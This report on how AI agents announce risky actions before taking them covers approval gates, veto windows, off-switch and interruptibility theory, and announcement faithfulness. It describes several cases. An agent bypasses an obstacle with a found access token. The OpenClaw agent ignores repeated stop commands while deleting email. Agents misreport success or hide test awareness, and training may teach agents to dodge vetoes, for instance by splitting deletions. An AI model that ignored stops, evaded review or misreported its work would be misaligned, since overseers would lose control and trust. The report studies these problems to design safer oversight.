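| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The engineer may never find out |

A coding agent's permission prompts are at level 5. Railway's dashboard gives customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, which is close to level 6. Level 6 is the highest level at which a telegraph gives the person a chance to stop the action, because from level 7 upwards they hear about it only afterwards.

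### Consent and exception in aviation

Aviation researchers call these two arrangements management by consent and management by exception. Under consent, the automation needs the pilot's explicit agreement before it acts. Under exception, it can start an action by itself, and the pilot steps in only to stop it.

Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots for *Automation management strategies*. The pilots strongly preferred consent, mostly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards exception when the task was less critical, which is sensible, but also when they were short of time or had a heavy workload. People are most likely to miss something that needs a veto under those conditions.

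People can also give explicit consent without noticing a problem. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents each while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the automation carried it out in the wrong way. Pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Similarly, an engineer might approve the deletion of a volume without realising that its backups will be deleted too.

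Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes a case from his simulator research. Pilots whose software loaded the controllers' instructions straight into the aircraft's systems were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they responded late or tried to fix an autopilot that was working correctly.

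Olson and Sarter's experiment tested only consent, but Ruff and colleagues compared consent with exception directly in research on drones, which Mitchell and colleagues summarise. In one experiment, people supervised up to four drones and did better under consent than under exception. A later experiment found no significant difference, perhaps because people under exception usually carried out the computer's recommendation themselves before the time ran out, treating the veto window as an approval gate. In a follow-up, shorter time limits for overriding the computer increased workload and worsened performance.

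Mitchell and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 12 people each supervised four simulated drones. Three of them used software that armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds. This group had the best average score, but it tended to destroy more targets that were no longer on the mission's list than two of the other three groups did. The evidence is weak, because the whole experiment produced only eight such mistakes and the difference was not statistically significant. The group with the least help from the software showed the same tendency, so the veto window may not have been the cause. None of the groups used an approval gate.

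Even an attentive overseer may find it hard to know when to veto. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods asked air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers to work through imagined incidents in a future system where aircraft chose their own routes and controllers stepped in only when necessary. Controllers found it difficult to justify stepping in early, but if they waited, they had to take over a situation that was already getting worse. An engineer with a veto window has a similar problem, because the evidence may be thin when the window opens and there may be no time to act on better evidence later. A third option, "hold this until I have checked", would help, but only if the engineer sees the announcement in time to choose it.

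### Choosing a default

When nobody answers, an approval gate causes a delay until somebody does. A veto window lets the action go ahead unreviewed, with an expected lasting loss of pLu, the product of the probability of harm, the possible loss and the share of it that nobody can recover. The approval gate is therefore the better default if

loss from the delay < pLu.

The table compares the two for actions an agent might announce at three in the morning, with invented figures.

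| Action | Loss from waiting until morning | Expected loss from going ahead | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a volume and its only backups | $2 | $100 | Approval gate |
| Send customer records to a new address | $20 | $500 | Approval gate |
| Send a routine reply to a customer | $5 | $1 | Veto window |
| Disconnect a server that is spreading a fault | $5,000 | $50 | Very short veto window, or none |

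For rare disasters, where p is hard to estimate, an approval gate is the safer choice unless waiting could be just as harmful.

The two rules also fail differently when the overseer is present but overloaded. In the earlier example, a group of agents announces 100 deletions an hour and the engineer can review only 90. Under an approval gate, the other ten join a queue, which reaches 80 after eight hours. The queue is a nuisance, but everyone can see it. Under a veto window, ten deletions an hour go ahead without review, and the screen looks as if the engineer is keeping up. If one deletion in 100 is harmful and costs $10,000, the expected loss from those ten is $1,000 an hour.

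An approval gate protects the volume more reliably when the engineer is absent than when they are in a hurry, because it does not guarantee a careful review. An engineer with 80 requests waiting may approve them all to get the agents moving again, or write a rule that approves them automatically.

If the service that delivers announcements breaks down, an approval gate stops the work, whereas under a veto window, the agent treats every undelivered announcement as permission to act. The software could avoid this by starting the countdown only when the engineer opens the announcement. Silence would then at least mean that the engineer had opened the announcement and not objected, though they might not have read it. This is a design inference rather than a tested result.

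### Why an agent would choose to wait

In all these arrangements, software outside the agent makes it wait. But when the agent at PocketOS hit an obstacle, it found an access token and another way to proceed, so it also matters whether an agent has any reason to wait when it could bypass that software.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this question with a simple mathematical model. A robot wants to do whatever is best for a person but is unsure how good a particular action would be. It has three choices:

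- It can act immediately, without giving the person a chance to stop it.
- It can switch itself off, which has a value of zero.
- It can tell the person what it wants to do and wait. The person then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes that the action has a 0.9 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.1 probability of being worth −50. Acting immediately has an expected value of

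0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

A person who always decides correctly would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Waiting for this person has an expected value of

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The robot therefore gains 5 by waiting, which is the expected harm that the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and it is better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot free information about the action, which cannot make a good decision-maker worse off.

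In the game, somebody always answers. If the perfect reviewer is away 30 per cent of the time and unanswered proposals lapse, an approval gate is worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. A veto window is worth 7.5, because the unreviewed actions still have an average value of 4. But if proposals stay open until the reviewer returns, the gate is worth almost 9, minus any loss from the delay. An approval gate is therefore much more useful if the agent can do other work while it waits.

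### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Real reviewers miss some bad actions and stop some good ones. If the person catches a share q of the bad actions and wrongly vetoes a share r of the good ones, the value of waiting is

9 × (1 − r) − 5 × (1 − q) = 4 + 5q − 9r.

Waiting is better than acting immediately only if 9r is less than 5q. The table shows the result for several reviewers, using catch rates from the experiments described earlier.

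| Reviewer | Bad actions caught (q) | Good actions vetoed (r) | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 9.00 |
| Volunteers with the fullest display | 75.8% | 14.2% | 6.51 |
| Volunteers with a short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 5.50 |
| Anthropic's testers, if they never refused a good command | 13.6% | 0% | 4.68 |
| The same catch rate, with random vetoes | 13.6% | 13.6% | 3.46 |

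At the testers' catch rate of 13.6 per cent, waiting is worthwhile only if they wrongly veto fewer than about 7.6 per cent of good actions. Anthropic did not report how often the testers did this. In everyday use, people refuse about 3 per cent of permission prompts. If reviewers wrongly vetoed that share of good actions, waiting would be worth 4.41, and the gain of 0.41 would have to outweigh the loss from the delay.

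The last row shows why a veto has to depend on the quality of the action. If a person stops actions at random, the robot would do better without the interruptions.

A poor reviewer is even less help with a riskier action. If the probability of the bad outcome doubles to 0.2, acting immediately has a value of −2, so the robot should switch itself off unless waiting has a value above zero. Waiting has a value of 8 with a perfect reviewer, but −0.64 with one who catches 13.6 per cent of bad actions, even if that reviewer never stops a good one. With the weaker reviewer, the robot should drop the action instead of asking, since the reviewer would probably approve it whether or not it was harmful.

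Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered people who make mistakes, but they assumed that mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. In their model, the probability that the person allows an action of value U is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a more error-prone person. However large β is, the person never does worse than toss a coin, and so stops at least half of the harmful actions. The testers stopped far fewer. The model therefore does not describe somebody who has got into the habit of saying yes.

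*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's errors are typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. To use this result, an agent would still need good estimates of how often its reviewer is wrong.

### An agent that is sure of itself

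The robot has a reason to wait because it is uncertain whether its action is good. Suppose it believes that only one action in 1,000 is bad, and that a good action is still worth +10 and a bad one −50. Acting immediately is then worth 9.94 on average, and waiting for a perfect reviewer adds only 0.05. If the reviewer catches 13.6 per cent of bad actions, waiting is worse than acting immediately when the reviewer wrongly vetoes more than about one good action in 1,500.

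A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting. If it also thinks the person might make a mistake, it has a reason to bypass them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this can be the right decision. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But the robot acts on its beliefs, which may be false. The storage agent could mistakenly believe, with the same certainty, that it is deleting a test copy.

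An agent can also know exactly what its owner wants and still be missing a fact. The storage agent may know that the company wants to keep its customer records but not that they are on this volume. It has a reason to ask only if it recognises that it could be wrong about the facts.

An agent that is much too uncertain chooses poorly between its options, so making it doubt everything is not a good solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that artificially raising a robot's uncertainty reduced its value to the person, and that the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. They recommend making the robot's uncertainty accurate. A company could test its own agent's accuracy by checking whether about 99 per cent of the deletions it rated 99 per cent safe were safe.

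The result also depends on the person being the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn the action's value from another source, it might do better to disable the off switch, learn the value, and then decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. Real agents usually have other sources, such as files, logs and web pages, so the game does not prove that an uncertain agent will always leave its off switch alone.

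### How training can teach an agent to avoid interruption

The robot in the game calculates which choice is best for the person. Developers often train real agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that bring higher rewards. If being interrupted means losing reward, the agent may learn to avoid interruptions even though nobody intended this.

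*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for going outside and carrying boxes in. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing.

Suppose the robot does a single job, and a reward one step later counts for 90 per cent of its value. Going outside earns nothing itself but leads to a reward of 1 on the next step, so the trip is worth 0.9. If a person interrupts half of the trips, their average value falls to 0.45. Sorting boxes inside is worth 0.6, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner would rather have it outside on dry days.

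An agent that loses its reward whenever somebody vetoes an action could similarly learn to avoid whatever triggers an announcement. It might split a large deletion into small ones that fall below the threshold. If there is a veto window, it might learn to announce actions at night, when nobody objects. These are inferences from the warehouse example, not observed behaviour.

Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent that neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it eventually learns to act in the way that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Their method treats an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's behaviour rather than as part of the task.

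Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action as

reward + 0.9 × value of the best next action.

Once the robot is outside, the best next action is to carry a box, which is worth 1. Q-learning therefore values the trip at 0.9 even if a person often carries the robot back in. A related method, Sarsa, uses the next action the robot actually takes. That action is sometimes the forced return, so Sarsa values the trip at 0.45 and the robot stays inside. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a small change to Sarsa, so that after an interruption it uses an action the robot would have chosen for itself.

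### The conditions behind the proof

The proofs for Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other. An agent that has permanently deleted the only copy of some records cannot return to a situation where they exist, so the proofs do not cover irreversible actions, for which telegraphing matters most. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result without this assumption, but for an idealised agent that no computer could run in full.

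The robot also has to keep trying every action, which it cannot do if people always interrupt it in the same situation. The proofs therefore allow the robot to sometimes ignore the stop button during training, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. On one of the suggested schedules, with its constant set to 1, the robot would still ignore about one press in 14 after a million steps. A smaller constant makes this rarer but leaves the robot less room to explore. Developers can accept ignored presses in a simulation, but not when an agent is working with a company's live database.

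Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward correctly describes the task, and their results concern long-run behaviour, so they do not guarantee anything about the next deletion. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. Many of the reinforcement learning methods used to train language models are policy-search methods, so the proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa do not automatically apply to them.

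*Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) places the result within the larger problem of corrigibility, or how to build an advanced agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes. An agent that has not learned to avoid interruptions could still infer from its goals that being stopped would prevent it from finishing, or it could fail to obey a stop for some other reason. Training several agents together adds another difficulty, because an agent may learn from interruptions to the others.

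### How to count a veto in training

If developers score every vetoed task as a failure, they give the agent a reason to avoid announcements. Suppose finishing a task earns 1, a veto earns 0, and reviewers wrongly veto 10 per cent of good deletions. Announcing a good deletion then earns 0.9 on average, whereas deleting without an announcement earns 1. If the training software detects one unannounced deletion in 20, the penalty for each detected deletion has to be greater than 2 for announcing to score higher.

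Leaving vetoed runs out of the training data also makes actions look safer than they are. Suppose ten of 100 proposed deletions are harmful, and reviewers stop eight of them and none of the good ones. Only two of the remaining 92 are harmful, so the data show a harm rate of about 2 per cent, when 10 per cent of the proposed deletions were harmful. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted runs is likely to bias what the agent learns.

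Yudkowsky roughly summarises their approach as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. If it expected a reward of 0.8, a veto counts as 0.8, so the agent has no reason to avoid future vetoes. But the agent also learns nothing from the veto about whether the deletion was a mistake. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the veto is valuable because the robot learns something about the action from it.

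Developers can keep both benefits by scoring the proposed action separately from the interruption. A good deletion should count as a success even if a reviewer wrongly vetoed it, and a harmful one should receive the same penalty whether or not somebody stopped it. Skipping a required announcement should carry an additional penalty, even if the deletion was harmless. In the example, announcing a good deletion would earn 1 instead of 0.9, so even a small penalty for skipping the announcement would make announcing score higher.

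To do this, developers have to find out whether each vetoed action was harmful, because counting every veto as correct would also teach the agent the reviewers' mistakes. In a simulated environment, the software can carry out the action in a copy and examine the result. In a live system, somebody has to check what was on the volume.

If an approval gate holds a request to delete a volume overnight and the task runs out of time, scoring the task as a failure would teach the agent not to ask when nobody is there. The score should instead depend on whether the agent was right to ask and whether it left the volume alone while it waited. These scoring rules are inferred from the off-switch game and from proofs about much simpler learners, so developers would need to test them on agents built on language models.

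## Whether the agent does what it announced

An agent can wait for approval, receive it and then do something else. The announcement may describe the action wrongly, the situation may change before the action happens, or the agent may give a reason that had little to do with its choice.

### Describing one action and taking another

Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use agents for five tasks. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it carried out. For example, an agent planning a trip listed "click July 4th" for the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9th selected.

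Anyone who read only the list would have thought the dates were right. The list recorded actions as they happened and did not announce them in advance, and the study was too small to show how common such errors are in everyday use. But the same error in an announcement would make the traveller's approval worthless, because they would agree to 4 July and get a hotel room for 9 July.

An agent that works by clicking produces text about each step as well as the click itself, and the two may not match. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured this mismatch in agents that operate phone apps. At each step, a second model read the agent's reasoning and worked out the action it implied. The researchers then compared both the implied action and the actual one with the correct action.

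| | The agent did the right thing | The agent did the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| Its reasoning implied the right action | Ideal | Execution gap |
| Its reasoning implied a wrong action | Reasoning gap | Both wrong |

Execution gaps were more common than reasoning gaps. Larger models had fewer gaps overall, but even the largest had sizeable execution gaps. The models tested were openly available ones from 2025, so the rates may differ for current agents. Execution gaps are more dangerous for an overseer because the agent describes what the overseer wants and then does something else. When the reasoning and the action are both wrong, this measure does not show whether the agent did what its reasoning implied.

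An agent's text can refuse a malicious request while its tool calls attempt it. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) measures how often this happens. An agent can also pass on another agent's mistake. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

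A tool call may pass through several pieces of software before reaching the tool, and one of them may change it, so the model is not always at fault when an action differs from its announcement. According to *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026), people who analyse failures usually read the call and its result but not what each piece of software received, so they wrongly blame the model. AI judges that relied on the failure log agreed with the true cause hardly more often than chance, scoring at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper's own method scored 0.77. An announcement can therefore match the agent's call and still be wrong about what the cloud provider will receive.

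### When the situation changes after the announcement

An agent that works from screenshots acts on a picture of the screen that is a few seconds old. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average delay of 6.51 seconds between taking a screenshot and acting on a standard set of desktop tasks. The paper calls an action stale if it was valid when the agent chose it but not when the agent carried it out.

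The NightWatch system adds a small model that monitors the screen continuously. Just before the agent clicks, this model estimates whether the target is still there, whether anything covers it and whether a dialog box has appeared. If the probability of a problem is high enough, the software discards the click and the agent looks at the screen again. NightWatch can also interrupt the agent's reasoning when something important happens, and it prompts the agent to continue as soon as the screen has settled.

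In a colour-matching game, for instance, the agent chose a cyan square, but the squares moved during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click, so the click would have landed on orange. NightWatch discarded that click, and the agent's next one was correct.

Su and colleagues tested NightWatch with a larger and a smaller agent on 100 desktop tasks and on 49 web tasks in which the page changes by itself.

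| Measure | Agent | Without NightWatch | With NightWatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale actions, desktop | Larger | 17.4% | 8.3% |
| Stale actions, desktop | Smaller | 17.2% | 11.8% |
| Tasks completed, desktop | Larger | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| Tasks completed, changing web pages | Larger | 39.5% | 44.2% |
| Tasks completed, changing web pages | Smaller | 34.7% | 34.7% |

The improvement from 39.5 to 44.2 per cent may be due to chance, because results varied by four or five points between runs. The best evidence for discarding clicks comes from a test on the changing web pages with only that feature switched off. The share of clicks and similar actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6 to 15.9 per cent. On the desktop tasks, NightWatch discarded only about three actions per 100 tasks, so the drop in stale actions must have come mostly from its other features.

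With a simpler system, which compared the pixels around the target before each click, the larger agent completed only 33.3 per cent of the web tasks, fewer than it completed with no check. The simpler system could not tell a harmless refresh of the page from a change that mattered. NightWatch is limited too, because every click will be out of date if the screen changes faster than the agent can produce one.

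Telegraphing makes this problem worse because a 60-second response window is about nine times as long as the average delay that Su and colleagues cite. Rechecking the volume just before deleting it is therefore worthwhile, even after a short window or if the agent never uses a screen.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

Suppose the storage agent announces that it will delete a volume because nobody uses it. An engineer who accepts this reason will expect the agent to leave busy volumes alone. But if the agent really chose the volume because its name begins with "test", it may delete a busy one next. The engineer would have approved an accurately described deletion but drawn the wrong conclusion about later ones.

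Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. One way to test it is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out part of what led to the answer.

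Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used such hints on an openly available model from OpenAI. The training hints changed its answers to general-knowledge questions 35 per cent of the time. Hase and Potts also describe earlier research in which models interpreted evidence selectively to reach conclusions that seemed settled in advance. Larger models were not more faithful to begin with.

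These experiments mostly use multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how often an agent gives a false reason for a deletion. A company could test its own agent in a copy of its systems. It would change only how recently somebody used the volume, then only the volume's name, and see which change affects the agent's decision.

Reading a model's reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

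Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, considers this a reason to examine a model's internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one method. One language model describes in words the numbers inside another, and a third tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description. Training rewards the describing and reconstructing models for an accurate reconstruction, which favors descriptions that include the information in the numbers.

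When Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The method could in principle reveal that an agent doubts whether a volume is really unused. But the training does not directly reward true descriptions, so a plausible description may still be wrong. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. An overseer should use these tools for extra warnings, not as proof that an announcement is honest.

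### Tying the announcement to the command

Software outside the agent can prevent many false descriptions by writing the announcement itself and controlling what happens next. In the storage example, this would work as follows:

1. The agent sends a request to delete a particular volume. The software stores the exact command without running it.
2. The software looks up the volume's identifier with the cloud provider and writes the announcement from what it finds, including the last write eleven minutes ago and the loss of the only backups.
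3. The software locks the command. If the agent wants to delete a different volume, it has to send a new request, which needs a new announcement.
4. The engineer approves the deletion, or a veto window ends without an objection. This permission covers the stored command once and expires after a set time.
5. Just before the deletion, the software looks up the volume again. If somebody has written to it, connected it to a server or changed its backups, the announcement lapses and nothing happens.
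6. Otherwise, the software sends the stored command and compares it with the provider's record of what arrived.

The lock commits the agent to its target when it announces the deletion, much as some game enemies fix their aim before they strike. The agent can still cancel the deletion but cannot redirect it. This design is an inference from the research on mismatches and stale actions, and nobody appears to have tested the full design with overseers.

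The facts in the announcement should come from the software because an agent may find the right information and still ignore it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which tests agents on 656 cases, argues that an action needs current evidence about its exact target. It finds that agents may retrieve relevant information and then act without the decisive evidence. The storage agent could similarly see the date of the last write and proceed anyway.

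The second look at the volume can catch a mistake that the engineer missed. A volume in use keeps changing, whereas an old test copy normally does not. Suppose customers' bookings reach the live volume at random, once every eleven minutes on average. The probability of at least one write during a 60-second window is

1 − exp(−1/11) ≈ 0.09,

so the check would rarely help. Over an hour, the probability is

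1 − exp(−60/11) ≈ 0.996.

Waiting an hour would therefore almost certainly expose the mistake even if nobody read the announcement, and it would do little harm if the volume really were unused.

Designers need to choose the conditions carefully, as the failure of the pixel-comparing system shows. If a monitoring program wrote a small file to every volume each minute, even real test copies would never stay unchanged for an hour. The software should ignore that file but not new customer records.

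A booking could also arrive in the short gap between the last check and the deletion. The safest arrangement is for the cloud provider to check and delete in one operation, deleting the volume only if the time of the last write still matches the one in the announcement.

Some commands are harder to lock. If the agent asks to run a script, somebody could change the script after the engineer approves it, so the software has to lock the file's contents as well as its name. If the command deletes every volume whose name begins with "test", the software should replace that pattern with a list of the matching volumes before the response window opens. Otherwise, the command could also delete a volume that somebody creates during the window.

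Clicks are harder still, because users learn nothing useful from "click at this position". In the travel example, selecting the wrong date does no harm until the agent clicks the button that books the room. The software could hold that click and write the announcement from the completed form, which would show 9 July even if the agent had intended a different date.

None of this makes the action a good one. The software would lock a command to delete the live volume just as securely as a command to delete a test copy. It also cannot detect the agent's reason for deleting the volume.

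### Whether reviewers should read the agent's explanation

Anthropic limits the automated check in Claude Code to the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and removes even the agent's descriptions of those calls. Otherwise, the agent could cause a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action.

Anthropic also tried giving the check the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, but the check then did worse on cases where an agent had done more than the user wanted. Anthropic thinks a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's view of events more influence. With only the tool calls, the check missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. Giving it the user's messages as well as the tool calls was a compromise between the two.

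Research on how agents report finished work supports this caution. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that report success when they have failed. On one set of tasks, agents sounded confident whether or not their actions had worked, and AI judges treated this confidence as evidence of success. The rate of false success reports was 3 per cent in settings where an independent process could verify the agent's actions, compared with 44 to 52 per cent elsewhere. These settings may have differed in other ways, but the result favours checking the system itself over relying on the agent's account.

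If the agent asks to cancel a job that the user never named, the check cannot determine whether the agent found the job's name in a list or made it up, because the check leaves out the results of tool calls. Anthropic accepts this drawback because those results can include web pages and files with hidden instructions meant to take control of an agent, and the check is safer if it never reads them.

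The case for hiding the explanation is weaker when the reviewer is a person who knows the business. A command to delete a storage volume shows what the agent will do but not what it believes the volume contains. If the agent adds that it is "removing an unused test copy", an engineer who knows that the volume holds customer records can see at once that the agent is mistaken. The same explanation would not help an automated check that has no information about the volume's contents, because it shows only that the agent thinks the deletion is safe.

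An engineer who doesn't know the volume may be just as easy to persuade as the check. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people refused more of the unsafe requests when they saw the exact details, the user's instruction and the earlier steps, which are facts about the action rather than arguments for it.

A reasonable compromise is to show people the facts from the software first and the agent's explanation below them, clearly labelled as the agent's account. An engineer could then compare the agent's claim of "unused" with the software's record of "last write eleven minutes ago". The automated check would see only the facts it needs and never the explanation. It would be easy to test whether this order helps by giving some reviewers the explanation first, some the facts first and some no explanation.

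The two kinds of monitoring can also work together. Anthropic points out that a check on actions can stop a harmful command even if the agent hides its motives, while a separate monitor that reads the reasoning may detect a bad intention behind a command that looks harmless.

### Training agents to write accurate announcements

Models are poor at predicting their own behaviour, so asking an agent what it will do may be unreliable. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how often they would, for example, give up a correct answer under pressure, then compared the predictions with what the models did. The average correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. But asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so they seemed to have no special knowledge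 of themselves.

The models also described themselves too favourably, predicting less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. Engineers should therefore put little trust in an agent's promise, at the start of a task, never to delete anything important. A telegraph is probably more reliable because it concerns a single action that the agent has already chosen. If that action is a tool call, the software can read the command directly, so the agent doesn't need to predict anything.

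Training may still help with plans, explanations and actions that are hard to describe automatically. Developers could give an agent's announcement to a separate reader, usually another AI model, which predicts what the agent will do next. The more the announcement improves the prediction, the higher the agent's score. This is similar to the legibility score for robots, but it evaluates words instead of the arm's movement.

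The closest experiment concerns refusals. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to describe how it handles certain kinds of request, such as those that encourage discrimination. The model wrote its description without seeing its response to a particular request, and other copies of the model judged whether the description and the response were consistent. Training rewarded descriptions that matched the model's behaviour.

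To test the descriptions, a different AI model used them to write new requests that the trained model should refuse. The trained model refused 92 per cent of them, up from 36 per cent before training, and still complied with almost all the requests that its description said it would accept.

Pres and colleagues also measured how much the descriptions helped a reader predict whether the model would refuse. Their formula is

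gain = (accuracy with description − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a reader's predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without a description and 94 per cent with it, the gain is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. The original descriptions made the reader's predictions slightly worse, with an actual gain of −0.09. Training raised this to 0.81.

The comparison with a reader who sees no description is essential. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that an AI reader can predict a model's behaviour without using the explanation. For example, if an agent lists files before almost every task, a reader will predict the listing whatever the announcement contains. Hase and Potts dealt with a similar problem by choosing questions on which the model and the reader disagreed, so the reader had to rely on the model's reasoning.

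One training method rewarded reasoning that helped a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. This training made a monitor 35 percentage points more accurate at detecting when a hint had influenced an answer, but improved predictions on more varied questions by only two points. It also did not carry over from hints in favour of an answer to hints against one. An agent that learns to explain why it deletes volumes may therefore not learn to explain why it skipped a backup.

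No published experiment appears to have trained an agent to write announcements that let a reader predict its next tool call. *SPADE-Bench*, a test mentioned in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measures how far an agent's tool calls depart from its declared plan, so it could help evaluate such training. The training itself is still a proposal, and existing experiments suggest several problems with it.

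An announcement can be too vague to check. Without extra safeguards, the model that Pres and colleagues trained tended to claim that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, which was hard to contradict and useless for predicting anything. An agent might similarly announce "routine maintenance" before every action. A test of its announcements should therefore require the reader to predict the exact command and its target, and give no credit for predicting only "some kind of maintenance".

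Pres and colleagues expect their method to miss behaviour that seldom appears in training. Irreversible deletions are rare in most agents' work, so developers would have to include many of them in simulated tasks, along with similar cases in which the agent should not delete the data.

An announcement can also mislead a reader while letting them predict the agent's action. If an agent announces "Delete test-copy-3, which nobody uses" when people do use it, the reader can still predict the command perfectly. Training could discourage this by having the reader also predict the consequences, such as which services will stop working, and then running the deletion in the simulation to check. Even perfect predictions would not make the deletion safe, so the training would need a separate penalty for harm.

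Developers must also decide whether to correct the announcement or the action. If the agent announces 4 July and selects 9 July, training it to announce "9 July" would make the announcement accurate and let the traveller notice the mistake, but the agent would still choose the wrong date. Pres and colleagues also tried training the model's behaviour to match its descriptions. This cut its failures on a test of harmful requests from 15 to 0.5 per cent, but refusals of ordinary requests rose from 1 to 10 per cent. An agent trained this way to do what it announces might also become more reluctant to do useful work.

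## Making the stop take effect

An agent may carry on even after an overseer has read its accurate announcement, seen the danger and said no. This happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment and safety research at Meta.

### The OpenClaw incident

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat apps. Yue ran hers on a Mac mini and first tried it on a small test inbox, where it worked well. She describes what happened when she moved on to her real inbox in two posts reproduced by Willison (2026).

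Yue asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Her real inbox was far larger than her test inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces the older parts with a summary, which developers call compaction. According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

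The agent then started deleting, and its commands appeared in the chat on her phone. A comment in one command described a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February except messages on a keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini. She later told the agent that she could not get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host" (IBTimes UK, *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*).

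The extent of the damage is unclear. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the loss at hundreds of emails, but an AI system wrote that summary. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover them.

Four of the five steps that an intervention needs went well.

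| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| The signal appears | The commands showed up in the chat on Yue's phone |
| The overseer notices it | She was asking about them by 6:00 |
| She understands it | Apparently by 6:01 |
| She decides what to do | She told the agent not to do it at 6:01 |
| The stop takes effect | Three messages failed, and only ending the processes on the computer worked |

The chances of the five steps multiply, so when the last step failed, the other four were useless until she reached the computer, and a clearer warning would not have helped her.

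Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Her trial was sensible, but the small inbox never triggered compaction, so the trial could not expose the fault. To find out whether its agent keeps to a rule, a company should test the agent on tasks long enough to trigger compaction several times.

### Keeping the rule outside the conversation

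The approval gate Yue thought she had was only an instruction telling the model to wait for approval. A model can lose track of an instruction in a long conversation, whereas software outside the model keeps enforcing the rule.

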